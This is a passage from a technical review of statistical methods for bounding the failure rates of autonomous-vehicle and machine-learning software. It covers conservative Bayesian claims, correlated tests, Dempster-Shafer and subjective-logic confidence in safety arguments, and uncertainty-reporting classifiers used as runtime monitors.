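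The early drop comes from the second row of the table, a vehicle that fails every winter scenario but is safe in summer. One safe winter scenario rules this vehicle out, which removes some of the weight that supported the claim. The result doesn't depend on the vehicle being so unrealistic. If the winter pfd in that row were 0.05 instead of 1, the confidence after 1,000 winter scenarios would be the same to many decimal places.

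The later decline comes from the third row. A vehicle with a winter pfd of 0.0001 has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 winter scenarios safely, while a vehicle that never fails in winter is certain to. A long enough safe record therefore makes it more likely that the vehicle is perfect in winter than that it is just good, and under this prior every vehicle that is perfect in winter is unsafe in summer. Zhao and colleagues found the same effect in their two cities and called it a "too good to be true" case. The third row is also more plausible than the second, since a vehicle might meet no cyclists in winter and misjudge them in summer.

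The assessor can prevent the decline by making the stronger claim that she is 90% confident summer is no worse than winter, whatever the winter pfd turns out to be. The worst case then approaches 0.915 as winter driving accumulates. But she needs evidence for this claim, because it rules out the possibility that an excellent winter vehicle is especially likely to be worse in summer.

### Logs that count failures without saying what kind

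So far, each test has had only two possible outcomes, pass or fail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider two kinds of failure when the log doesn't show which kind occurred. Their example is a safety monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor fails if it intervenes needlessly (a false positive) or allows a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). Recording which kind of failure occurred can be laborious, because if the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

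The assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor's total failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10<sup>−10</sup> per decision. She also assumes a lower limit, either on the total only or on each kind of failure separately (10<sup>−15</sup> for each). Salako and Muhammad calculate how many correct decisions she needs to be 95% confident in an upper bound on the total. If there are no failures, she needs the same number for all four combinations of log and lower limit.

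One failure separates them. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, which support a certain bound, and then fails once. The number of further correct decisions needed to restore 95% confidence in that bound is:

| What the log records | Lower limit on | Further correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Only that a failure occurred | the total, or each kind | about 9 billion |
| Which kind of failure occurred | each kind | more than 10 trillion |
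| Which kind of failure occurred | the total only | no number is enough |

If the log shows a false negative, a sceptic can suppose that nearly all of a good monitor's rare failures would be false positives, which makes the false negative strong evidence that this monitor is not good. If the only lower limit is on the total failure rate, she can suppose that a good monitor never produces false negatives, and a single one then reduces confidence that the monitor is good to zero. She could argue the same way about a false positive. She cannot use either argument with the coarse log, because it doesn't distinguish the two kinds of failure and a good monitor is allowed to fail occasionally.

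Salako and Muhammad conclude that coarse data can give "dangerously optimistic" results even when the assessor uses them conservatively. This is an instance of dilation. The bound from the coarse log is correct for an assessor who knows only the number of failures. But she also knows that the bound would drop if anyone looked up the kind of failure, whichever kind it was, so a safety case that relies on the coarse bound is hard to defend.

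As a remedy, they calculate the worst case for every possible split of the failures into kinds and use the lowest result. If the assessor has a lower limit only on the total, that result is zero after any failure, so the assessor needs a separate limit for each kind. The evidence they suggest for these limits includes benchmarks on which the best pedestrian detectors still make mistakes. Such benchmarks make a limit above zero plausible, but they measure error rates many orders of magnitude above 10<sup>−15</sup> and give little indication of the limit's value.

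### Tests that pass together

All these calculations treat tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this. In their model, the result of each test can depend on the one before. Let *x* be the pfd and λ the probability that a failure follows a failure. The probability of *n* passes in a row is then

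(1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*)]<sup>*n* − 1</sup>.

If λ = *x*, the tests are independent and this equals (1 − *x*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If λ = 1, every test repeats the result of the first, and the probability is 1 − *x* however many tests there are. A system with a pfd just above 0.0001 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor considers the claim that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 0.0001. The assessor has a complete prior for the pfd and gives a 5% probability to positively correlated tests and another 5% to negatively correlated ones. As the system passes more tests, the worst-case confidence in the claim at first stays close to the confidence for independent tests. It then peaks and falls towards zero, while the confidence for independent tests approaches 100%. Salako and Zhao prove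 that the fall happens for any positive probability of positive correlation. The doubt about negative correlation has almost no effect, because a bad system whose failures alternate with successes would soon fail a test.

The earlier example with the two-point prior started with 80% confidence in a pfd of at most 0.0001 and a claim of 0.001. If a quarter of the remaining 20% belongs to systems whose tests all give the same result, the worst-case confidence in the claim peaks at about 91%, after some 3,300 passes, and never reaches the 95% that 1,731 independent passes would have given.

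Long stretches of easy driving can produce this kind of clustering, and so can a faulty check that misses every failure. The assessor needs to rule out such causes directly, by varying the routes and planting known failures to see whether the check detects them. Salako and Zhao mention preliminary results suggesting that a substantial prior probability that the pfd is exactly zero also limits the problem, because a clean record never reduces that probability.

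### Earning confidence in stages

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) use that probability of perfection in a method of gradual deployment, described in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. They estimate how likely a fleet is to get through a limited period without an accident caused by its self-driving functions, rather than trying to prove a very low accident rate before release. Each safe period then helps justify a longer one.

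Suppose the assessor gives a probability *P* to the system having no dangerous faults at all, and says nothing about the pfd if it has some. After a safe period, she wants the probability that the system will also get through a future period *k* times as long. If *y* is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the past period, this probability is

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*y*<sup>*k* + 1</sup>] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*y*].

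The worst case is a system that fails rarely enough to have survived so far but often enough to fail soon. For this system, with *P* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, *y* is about 0.69 and the probability of no accident is 94%. Reaching 95% would require lowering *k* to about 3 or, with *k* still at 5, raising *P* to about 0.92.

With *k* = 5 and a fleet of constant size, two months of safe operation cover the other ten months of a one-year pilot. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the growing fleet uses up the allowance faster, so one year of production covers about the next 1.45 years. In general, the period covered is √(*k* + 1) − 1 times the elapsed time. If the factory doubles its output after five years, the period covered drops from 7.2 years to 5.8.

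The first stage begins with no operating record, so the worst-case probability of avoiding an accident is just *P*. With *P* = 0.9, the assessor accepts a risk of up to 10%. Starting with a small fleet limits the harm from a persistent fault, but not the chance of an accident. A single accident caused by the system invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system has faults and the assessor has made no other claim about its pfd. Bishop and colleagues consider this approach reasonable for an early stage, when a good vehicle should have no accidents yet, but unsuitable for a large fleet that will eventually have some.

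The method also requires a constant pfd, so neither the vehicle nor its use may change. Bishop and colleagues expect this to hold for vehicles with fixed tasks in mines and factories, but not for vehicles on public roads, which are updated often and rely on machine learning too complex for anyone to assign a high probability to its being perfect. An emergency-braking monitor might be simple enough to justify such a probability. If it isn't, the assessor can use a pfd so small that it adds almost no risk over the period in question. If the operator extends the service to new streets or a new season, the assessor also needs a statement about φ.

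### Who justifies θ and φ?

The assessor's prior statements can matter more than the test record. The table gives the worst-case confidence after 200 safe summer scenarios, for different values of θ (used for both seasons) and φ:

| θ | φ | No winter scenarios | 1,000 safe winter scenarios | 10,000 safe winter scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.545 | 0.637 | 0.638 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.755 |
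| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.915 | 0.897 | 0.779 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.827 | 0.915 | 0.972 |

To choose θ, Zhao and colleagues would start from past experience, using the fraction of systems passing similar checks that later proved free of dangerous faults. That fraction is hard to find for machine learning, and confidence in conventional software has sometimes been badly misplaced. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. For vehicles, Zhao and colleagues rely on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They concede that more research is needed on how to support prior beliefs as strong as road safety requires.

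Formal methods for eliciting expert judgement can help in choosing θ. Salako and Muhammad say that these methods make the judgement transparent and reproducible, but do not uncover a single correct value. If several values are defensible, they recommend a sensitivity analysis. A developer has an interest in a high θ, since raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the number of passes needed in the single-environment example from 1,731 to 830. Someone else should therefore set θ, and they should do so before the tests begin so that the same results do not count twice.

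Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use weather and traffic to motivate φ = 0.9. In their example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. They don't derive 0.9 from these shares, and a short calculation suggests that it can't be derived from them. Let *a* be the failure rate in adverse scenarios and *o* the rate in ordinary ones. If these rates are the same in both seasons, the winter pfd is 0.14*a* + 0.86*o* and the summer pfd is 0.09*a* + 0.91*o*. Summer is then no worse than winter exactly when *a* is at least as large as *o*, which is nearly certain given what "adverse" means.

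Even if *a* were smaller than *o*, the summer pfd could be at most 0.91/0.86 times the winter pfd, or about 6% higher, so a vehicle could not be perfect in winter and unsafe in summer. The worst-case confidence after 1,000 winter scenarios would be about 0.92 instead of 0.847, and more safe winter driving would only raise it.

So if only the mix of scenarios changes, φ = 0.9 is too cautious. The remaining 10% of doubt makes sense only as doubt about whether the vehicle will behave differently, for instance because ordinary summer traffic includes more cyclists. An assessor can't estimate how often behaviour changes for the worse from the shares of 14% and 9%, or from the measured distance between the two seasons' scenarios, on which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plan to base φ. That estimate would require records of earlier vehicles that moved from one season or city to another, with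 their failure rates before and after.

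## How does Dempster-Shafer theory handle doubt about whether the tests are relevant?

An assessor who cannot estimate how often behaviour changes between two environments may still be willing to say, "I am 80% sure that these tests are relevant to the place of use." Dempster-Shafer theory has two operations for using such a judgement. Discounting weakens a piece of evidence that may be irrelevant, and Dempster's rule combines the evidence from several sources. Applying the two operations in a different order can change the result greatly.

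### Discounting and combining

For the claim that the system meets its target, such as a pfd of at most 0.001, a mass function assigns one weight to "meets", one to "does not meet", and one to "don't know", the set that contains both.

Glenn Shafer's 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* gives the discounting rule. If *r* is the probability that a source is relevant, the assessor multiplies each of its weights by *r* and adds the missing 1 − *r* to "don't know":

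*m*′(*A*) = *r* · *m*(*A*) for every set *A* other than "don't know",

*m*′(don't know) = *r* · *m*(don't know) + 1 − *r*.

Discounting assumes that a source's weights apply as given if the source is relevant, and that the source provides no evidence either way if it is not. Discounting therefore never turns support into opposition. For example, a clean record from an irrelevant environment is not evidence that the system fails.

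Dempster's rule combines two mass functions *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>. It multiplies each weight in one by each weight in the other and gives the product to the possibilities that the two sets share. Some pairs of sets share nothing, and the total weight *K* of those pairs measures the conflict between the sources. The rule discards it and scales up the rest:

*m*(*A*) = [sum of *m*<sub>1</sub>(*B*) · *m*<sub>2</sub>(*C*) over all pairs with *B* ∩ *C* = *A*] / (1 − *K*).

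Suppose two test campaigns without failures support the claim with weights of 0.95 and 0.90, and the remaining weight in each is on "don't know". The two campaigns don't conflict, so *K* = 0. The combined weight on "don't know" is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the combined belief in the claim is 0.995.

For clean test records, pooling the tests gives the same answer. By the formula for a clean record, 2,995 passes give 95% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.001, 2,302 passes give 90%, and all 5,297 together give 99.5%.

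### One doubt or two?

Now suppose that both campaigns used the same test environment, which the assessor judges to be relevant with probability 0.8. If she discounts each campaign first, the weights fall to 0.76 and 0.72, and combining them gives

1 − 0.24 × 0.28 = 0.933.

If she combines the campaigns first and discounts the result once, she gets

0.8 × 0.995 = 0.796.

The same doubt applies to both campaigns, so 0.796 is right. The first calculation treats it as two independent doubts, as if the environment could be relevant to one campaign and irrelevant to the other, so it gives a 96% chance that at least one campaign is relevant.

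The error grows with the number of campaigns. With ten campaigns at 0.95 each, discounting them separately gives a belief above 0.999999. Discounting the combined result once never gives more than 0.8, because repeating the tests in the same environment gives no evidence about whether that environment resembles the place of use.

Doubts can also be partly shared, as when two simulators use the same weather model. Let *x* be the probability that both campaigns are relevant, with each still relevant with probability 0.8. The belief is then 0.995*x* + 0.95(0.8 − *x*) + 0.90(0.8 − *x*):

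| How the two doubts are related | *x* | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| They are the same doubt | 0.80 | 0.796 |
| They are independent | 0.64 | 0.933 |
| At least one campaign is certainly relevant | 0.60 | 0.967 |

An assessor who doesn't know how the doubts are related can defend only the lowest figure. Even that figure depends on the campaigns' other doubts, 0.05 and 0.10, being independent. If the 0.10 doubt applies whenever the 0.05 doubt does, the second campaign adds nothing and the belief is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

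Discounting also treats relevance as unrelated to the test results, although a clean record can be evidence that the tests are irrelevant. Suppose the system has a 50% chance of passing all 5,297 tests in a relevant environment, but is certain to pass them in an irrelevant one because it is too easy. By Bayes' rule, a clean record lowers the probability of relevance from 80% to 67%. The 0.8 used for discounting must therefore be the assessor's judgement after she has seen the results.

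Tests can also be partly relevant. An assessor who is only 80% sure that the test conditions match those in use may be 95% sure that no event is more than three times as likely in use as in testing. She can then report a belief of 0.796 that the pfd is at most 0.001, and a higher belief of 0.95 × 0.995 = 0.945 in the weaker claim that it is at most 0.003.

### When the sources contradict each other

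Lotfi Zadeh criticised Dempster's rule with a medical example. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, and the product of their probabilities for it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999, which comes from conflicting diagnoses, and rescales the 0.0001 to 1. The rule therefore makes the tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

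Several researchers proposed rules that do something else with the conflict:

| Rule | Belief in a tumour | Where the conflict of 0.9999 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 1 | Nowhere: the rule discards it and rescales the rest |
| Yager | 0.0001 | "Don't know" |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.0001 | "One or the other", mostly "meningitis or concussion" (0.9801) |
| Smets | 0.0001 | The empty set, as a warning that something is wrong |

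Defenders of Dempster's rule, such as Rolf Haenni, reply that Zadeh misapplied it. The first doctor gives concussion a probability of zero, and the second does the same for meningitis. If both are completely reliable, the tumour is the only diagnosis left, and Bayes' rule would give the same result. Someone who doubts the doctors should discount their opinions before combining them. If each doctor is reliable with probability 0.9, independently of the other, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion a belief of 0.47 each, the tumour 0.01, and "don't know" 0.05.

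This defence seems right about the example, but it makes the answer depend on the discount rates. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) take the many alternative rules as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory.

In a safety case, the choice of rule can hide the bigger question of why the tests disagree. Suppose one campaign gives 0.95 support to the claim that the system meets its target, and another gives 0.90 support to the opposite. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.66 in the claim, while Yager's gives 0.095. Neither number helps much. If one campaign took place in clear weather and the other in fog, they tested different claims, and the assessor should combine the failure rates, weighting each by how common that weather is in deployment. If the conditions were the same, someone should find out why one campaign went badly.

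### Passing belief up a safety argument

A real safety case has many claims, which engineers often draw as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The top claim rests on subclaims, and these rest on evidence. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes three places where doubt can enter: the context, the evidence, and the inference from one claim to another. In a 2023 talk based on the paper, Burton's questions about evidence include whether test results represent performance in the field.

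*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Hoang and Kaâniche, 2015) gives each claim a belief and an uncertainty. It leaves out disbelief, presumably because a finished argument should not contain claims that its writers think are false. *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* (Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet, 2024) expresses each link between premises and conclusion as a logical statement and assigns a mass function to it. The method converts experts' judgements into numbers.

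In the example of the two campaigns, the premise is "the pfd is at most 0.001 in the test environment", with a belief of 0.995. The link is "if so, it is at most 0.001 in use", with a belief of 0.8. Dempster's rule multiplies the two beliefs, which gives a belief of 0.796 in the conclusion. Discounting for relevance is therefore the same as putting a belief of 0.8 on the link, which occurs only once.

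When a conclusion needs several premises, the assessor multiplies her beliefs in all the premises and in the link to get her belief in the conclusion. When any one premise is enough, she multiplies the doubts instead, as she did for the two campaigns. Both calculations assume that the sources are independent.

Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, works with similar quantities. An opinion on a claim consists of a belief *b*, a disbelief *d* and an uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1, and a base rate *a*, the probability of the claim without evidence. Herd, Zacchi and Burton used subjective logic in 2024 to formalise safety contracts. Herd, Kelly and colleagues extend it to whole arguments in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026). They see their method as a way to reassess confidence after each change to a machine learning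 system.

Their example is a small argument in which the top claim needs two subclaims. Every link has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. If the assessor fully believes all three pieces of evidence, the belief in the top claim is only 0.86, because every link adds some doubt. If the beliefs in the evidence are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, with some disbelief in the last two, the top claim has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21.

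The figure of 0.86 is not a lower bound, even if the subclaims are independent. Multiplying the beliefs in the two subclaims, 0.91 and 0.95, by the final link's 0.95 gives 0.82. Subjective logic's rule for "and" gives a higher figure because it moves part of the uncertainty into belief, by an amount that depends on the base rates. With base rates of 0.5, the rule gives a belief of 0.91 that both subclaims hold, whereas multiplying their beliefs gives 0.86. An assessor who wants a cautious figure should use 0.82.

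Herd and colleagues handle a shared assumption well. An assessor can attach "the test environment is relevant" to a claim as context, so that everything below that claim holds only under the assumption. When she needs an unconditional figure, she applies her doubt about the assumption once and marks it as used, so she doesn't discount for it twice. But she has to notice that the pieces of evidence share the assumption. Herd and colleagues admit that evidence is often not independent, for instance when several metrics use the same dataset or model.

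### Belief in a claim is not a failure rate

Subjective logic can also turn counts into opinions. With *r* favourable observations out of *n*, the belief is usually *r*/(*n* + 2), which is the lower bound given by Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model with a strength of 2. After 1,000 passes without a failure, the belief is 0.998.

That belief is about the next demand, not about whether the system meets a target. For the same record, the uniform prior gives only 63% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.001, and about 10% that it is at most 0.0001. Entering 0.998 as the belief that "the system meets its target" is therefore a serious error, and no later step in the argument will correct it.

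The same confusion can affect the choice of a combination rule. Subjective logic's cumulative fusion, its rule for independent sources, treats a belief of 0.95 as a summary of 38 favourable observations and a belief of 0.90 as a summary of 18. It adds the observations and gets a combined belief of 56/58, or 0.966, whereas Dempster's rule gives 0.995. Dempster's rule is right if the beliefs are confidence levels for a pfd, as pooling the 5,297 tests showed, and cumulative fusion is right if they summarise counts.

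If the belief that the pfd is at most 0.001 is 0.796, the remaining 0.204 is doubt about that claim. It does not mean that the system fails on 20.4% of demands, and it does not indicate how high the pfd would be if the claim were false. A belief of 0.95 in a pfd of at most 0.1 is as strong as a belief of 0.95 in a pfd of at most 0.001, but the permitted risk is a hundred times higher. Bloomfield and Rushby keep risk and confidence separate by treating a pfd as part of a claim and confidence as a judgement about the claim.

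### Adding up the doubts

An assessor who doesn't want to assume independence can use a simpler bound. Suppose that the top claim needs three subclaims, each held with a confidence of 0.95. By the reasoning behind the Bonferroni correction, confidence in all three is at least 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.85. In general,

confidence in all the claims ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts).

This is known as the Fréchet lower bound. It also works for beliefs and other lower probabilities, because it holds for every distribution in a credal set. The true confidence depends on how the doubts are related:

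| How the three doubts are related | Confidence in all three claims |
|---|---|
| No two claims can be false together | 0.85 |
| The doubts are independent | 0.857 |
| All three are the same doubt | 0.95 |

Assuming independence raises the calculated confidence by only 0.007 here. If the doubts are shared, the assumption is harmless, because the argument needs every claim and the true confidence is then higher than the calculated one. Ignoring a shared doubt leads to overconfidence when several pieces of evidence support one claim, as with the two campaigns, where it raised the result from 0.796 to 0.933.

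The lower bound on joint confidence can fall to zero in a large argument. With 20 claims at 0.95 each, it is zero, while independence would give 0.36. To reach 0.95 for all 20, each claim would need a confidence of 0.9975. For a claim about a probability of failure on demand (pfd), that takes only about twice as many failure-free tests as 0.95 does, because the number of tests grows with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is one minus the confidence. But more tests in the same environment do not reduce doubt about whether that environment is relevant, and 20 separate relevance doubts of 0.01 would add up to 0.2, more than the 0.05 allowed for the whole argument.

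Bloomfield and Rushby used this bound in earlier work but no longer recommend it for general use. They object that it makes confidence fall towards the top of every argument, even when two subclaims are diverse reasons for believing the same thing and confidence should rise. They still find the bound useful for showing where an argument needs investigation.

### Implausible results

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, written for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, five used Bayesian networks, and one used weighted averages. They looked for variations on the published examples that produced implausible results, and found them for nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the other three, including the one by Guiochet and colleagues, had no worked example they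 could replicate.

One counterexample concerns a Dempster-Shafer technique by Ayoub and colleagues. The top claim is that engineers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all 21 identified hazards. Formal verification supports the claims about the first 20, each with a belief of 0.8, and a fault tree analysis and tests support the last. Graydon and Holloway then suppose that the evidence for hazard 20 is almost worthless, and finally that the analysts describe hazards 1 to 19 as a single hazard:

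| Version of the argument | Belief in the top claim | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, all evidence sound | 0.801 | 0.099 |
| 21 hazards, evidence for hazard 20 undermined | 0.765 | 0.096 |
| Same evidence, hazards 1 to 19 merged into one | 0.079 | 0.868 |

In the second version, the technique still accepts the argument because belief is much higher than uncertainty, so the sound evidence for other hazards hides the failure of the evidence for hazard 20. In the third, it rejects the argument, although the system and the evidence are the same and only the way of counting hazards has changed.

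The result also breaks a basic rule of probability, because confidence that all the hazards are under control cannot exceed confidence that any one of them is. The evidence for hazard 20 now supports its claim with a belief of only 0.05, so the belief in the top claim should be at most 0.05. Both 0.765 and 0.079 are higher. The figure of 0.765 is about what averaging over the hazards would give, which is the wrong way to combine claims that must all be true. The example therefore discredits this technique's combination rule but not belief functions in general. Graydon and Holloway likewise do not claim that the underlying theories are wrong.

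Adding up the doubts would give zero for all three versions. That is consistent for the second and third, but all the evidence in the first is sound.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that such cases cannot arise in their method, because assessors must judge an argument logically sound before they calculate anything. The assessors would reject the claim about hazard 20 and stop before calculating. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the example of merging hazards contrived, because arguments usually divide into natural parts. If someone splits one test campaign into ten, each part deserves less confidence than the whole.

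The logical check deals with a belief of 0.05, but it is less clear what happens to a claim that assessors accept hesitantly. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas averages subclaims that each cover a separate part of the problem. It gives 0.725 for two subclaims held at 0.95 and 0.5, and 0.909 if ten subclaims at 0.95 replace the stronger one. They intend this average to measure the share of concerns that the subclaims eliminate. But if the top claim is that every part is safe, confidence in it cannot exceed 0.5.

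Bloomfield and Rushby have a stronger reply to another counterexample. In a technique based on Bayesian networks, confidence in a system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4% when confidence in the completeness of the hazard list fell from 99.9% to 0.1%. They treat completeness as a condition on the whole step and multiply by the confidence in it, which would give 0.09% at the lower value. An assessor can treat the relevance of a test environment in the same way.

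### Trials with assessors

A proponent could also say that a technique is accurate in most cases even if it fails in extreme ones. Graydon and Holloway accept that this is possible, but say that showing it would take empirical studies, and they found very few.

The most informative trial tested the Dempster-Shafer method from Cyra and Górski's *Support for argument structures review and assessment* (2011). According to Graydon and Holloway, 31 Master's students judged the strength of short arguments on a five-point verbal scale. When students judged the same argument twice, their answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points (root mean square), depending on the type of argument. The method's results differed from the students' by 0.66 to 1.10 points.

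The method therefore matched the students about as well as the students matched themselves. But Cyra and Górski used the same experiment to set the method's parameters, which makes a good match easier. Students may also judge differently from experienced assessors, and agreement between the method and people does not show that either is right.

In another study, Nair and colleagues presented a related method to 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. These answers measure the experts' expectations, not how well the method works. Practitioners in later studies were less enthusiastic. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Diemert, Shortt and Weber in which participants doubted that a number could capture a nuanced assessment.

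Graydon and Holloway propose three tests that a technique should pass. It should give similar results when different people apply it to the same argument, and when people apply it to different but acceptable arguments for the same system. Systems with higher calculated confidence should also later have fewer accidents. This last test is the hardest to carry out, because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential.

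Some researchers would rather not use numbers. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* objects that the numbers are often "a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs", and Idmessaoud and colleagues offer a purely qualitative version of their own method. Ranking doubts as small or large avoids false precision, but it does not show when many small doubts add up to a large one.

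## Do models and monitors that report their own uncertainty tighten the bound?

The doubts in a safety argument are judgements that people make before the system goes into use, but a machine learning system can produce further evidence once it is running. Many classifiers attach an uncertainty to each answer, and a separate monitor can flag inputs that look unfamiliar. Either could lower the risk, since a vehicle that recognises fog can slow down or hand over to a driver. But an assessor can use the uncertainty about one image in a bound only if she knows how it relates to the failure rate.

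### One image and all images

Suppose the detector in the foggy town gives a dark shape a probability between 0.3 and 0.9 of being a person. That interval describes a single image, whereas the pfd is an average over all the images in use. A detector can give wide intervals for a few blurred shapes and still rarely fail, or give narrow intervals near 0 or 1 for every image and be wrong about one in twenty.

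Let *U*(*x*) be the highest probability of error that the model gives for its answer to input *x*. If this is at least as high as the true probability of error for all but a share ε of demands, then

pfd ≤ average of *U*(*x*) + ε,

because in the worst case the system fails on every demand where *U*(*x*) is too low. The average is over the demands in use, not those in testing. To support a pfd of 0.001, the two terms together must be at most 0.001, so someone has to show that the model's intervals are wrong on fewer than one demand in a thousand.

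### Sets and belief functions from a network

A credal classifier gives a set of probability distributions over the possible labels for each input. A common way to build one is to train several networks on the same data and take the range of their predictions. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, use a single network and compare each new image with the training images. Each training image adds evidence for its own label, with a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on its similarity to the new image in the network's internal features. The credal set contains every distribution that fits this evidence at least α times as well as the best one.

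If all the evidence favours "person" and its total weight is *e*, the probability of a person ranges from α<sup>1/*e*</sup> to 1. With α = 0.15, the range is 0.91 to 1 for *e* = 20, and 0.39 to 1 for *e* = 2. For an image unlike anything in the training data, there is almost no evidence, so the interval runs from nearly 0 to 1.

Löhr and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. As the corruption became more severe and accuracy fell, their credal sets widened more than those from the other credal methods they tried. Wider sets are a useful warning, but their width does not indicate how many answers are wrong, and whether the sets can carry a formal guarantee is an open question.

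A value of α that separates familiar from unfamiliar images well may be far too high for a bound. Löhr and colleagues used α = 0.95 to test how well the sets reveal unfamiliar images. For two labels, the usual large-sample approximation makes that a confidence level of only about 25%, even if the evidence consisted of real, independent observations.

In a simulated driving task, the same construction does bound a failure rate. A car can take a short route through three hazardous cells of a grid or a long detour around them. After eight crossings of a cell without a crash, the upper probability of a crash there is 0.21, and after twenty it is 0.09. Each upper probability *q* solves (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup> = 0.15, the formula for *N* tests without a failure. These bounds are valid because the car crosses the same cell repeatedly under unchanged conditions, whereas similar images may have quite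 different failure rates.

Evidential neural networks produce belief functions. In the version that Murat Sensoy, Lance Kaplan and Melih Kandemir introduced in 2018, the network outputs an amount of evidence *e<sub>k</sub>* for each of *K* labels. If the evidence sums to *E*, the belief in label *k* is *e<sub>k</sub>*/(*E* + *K*), and the weight on "don't know" is *K*/(*E* + *K*). For two labels, this is subjective logic's formula for turning counts into opinions, but the network computes the evidence from the image instead of counting observations.

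Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman argued in 2022 that training does not reward a network for getting the amount of evidence right. For example, one common training objective is the expected prediction error plus λ times a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution. If a share *p<sub>k</sub>* of the training labels for some kind of image are *k*, a sufficiently flexible network minimises this objective by outputting evidence *e<sub>k</sub>* = *p<sub>k</sub>*/λ for label *k*. The total evidence is then 1/λ. With λ = 0.1 it is 10, whether the developer trained the network on a hundred such images or a million, and with λ = 0 it grows without limit.

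The weight on "don't know" therefore reflects a setting the developer chose. For images unlike the training data, the objective does not constrain the evidence. An evidential network may still rank unfamiliar inputs as more uncertain, which would make it useful as a monitor, but this needs testing.

### Handing demands to a backup

A monitor can lower the risk by passing some demands to a backup, such as a human driver. In the foggy town, with 30% of people in fog and the rest in clear daylight, the detector misses about 48%. Suppose a fog sensor passes 90% of the foggy demands to the backup. Foggy demands then make up 3 of every 73 that remain, and the detector misses about 37% of the people it still has to find. If the sensor passes on only half of the foggy demands, the detector misses 42%.

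The same reasoning improves the bound for wholly new demands. If these make up a share *u* of demands in use and the tested risk is *q*, the earlier bound was *u* + (1 − *u*)*q*. With a monitor that misses a share *m* of the new demands and a backup that never fails, it becomes

*um* + (1 − *u*)*q*.

For *u* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.001, the bound falls from 0.011 to 0.002 if *m* is 0.1, and to 0.006 if *m* is 0.5. If the backup fails on a share *b* of the demands it receives, the bound rises by *b* times the share of all demands handed to it, including false alarms. A backup that receives 5% of all demands and fails on 1% of those adds 0.0005 to the bound.

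The formula assumes that the system fails on every new demand the monitor misses. Multiplying *m* by the model's failure rate would give a lower figure, but it would be safe only if the monitor's misses were independent of the model's failures. A monitor that uses the model's internal features may miss exactly the inputs on which the model fails.

The miss rate also has to hold in use, and it can depend heavily on what is unfamiliar. Löhr and colleagues measured how often a credal method is more uncertain about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one. Guessing would give 50%. The table compares their method with one that takes the range of predictions from ten networks:

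| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Ten networks | Löhr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | 91.8% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Blood cells | Tissue samples (PathMNIST) | 77.3% | 90.6% |
| Blood cells | Retina images | 6.7% | 99.5% |
| Blood cells | Breast scans | 2.5% | 98.3% |

The ten networks did well on photographs, but were nearly always more certain about a breast scan than about the blood cells they had learned to classify. An assessor who estimated *m* from the photographs would have been badly wrong about the scans. Löhr and colleagues' method did much better here, but we cannot tell from these five comparisons how well it would work with a low sun behind fog.

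### Estimating accuracy from alarms

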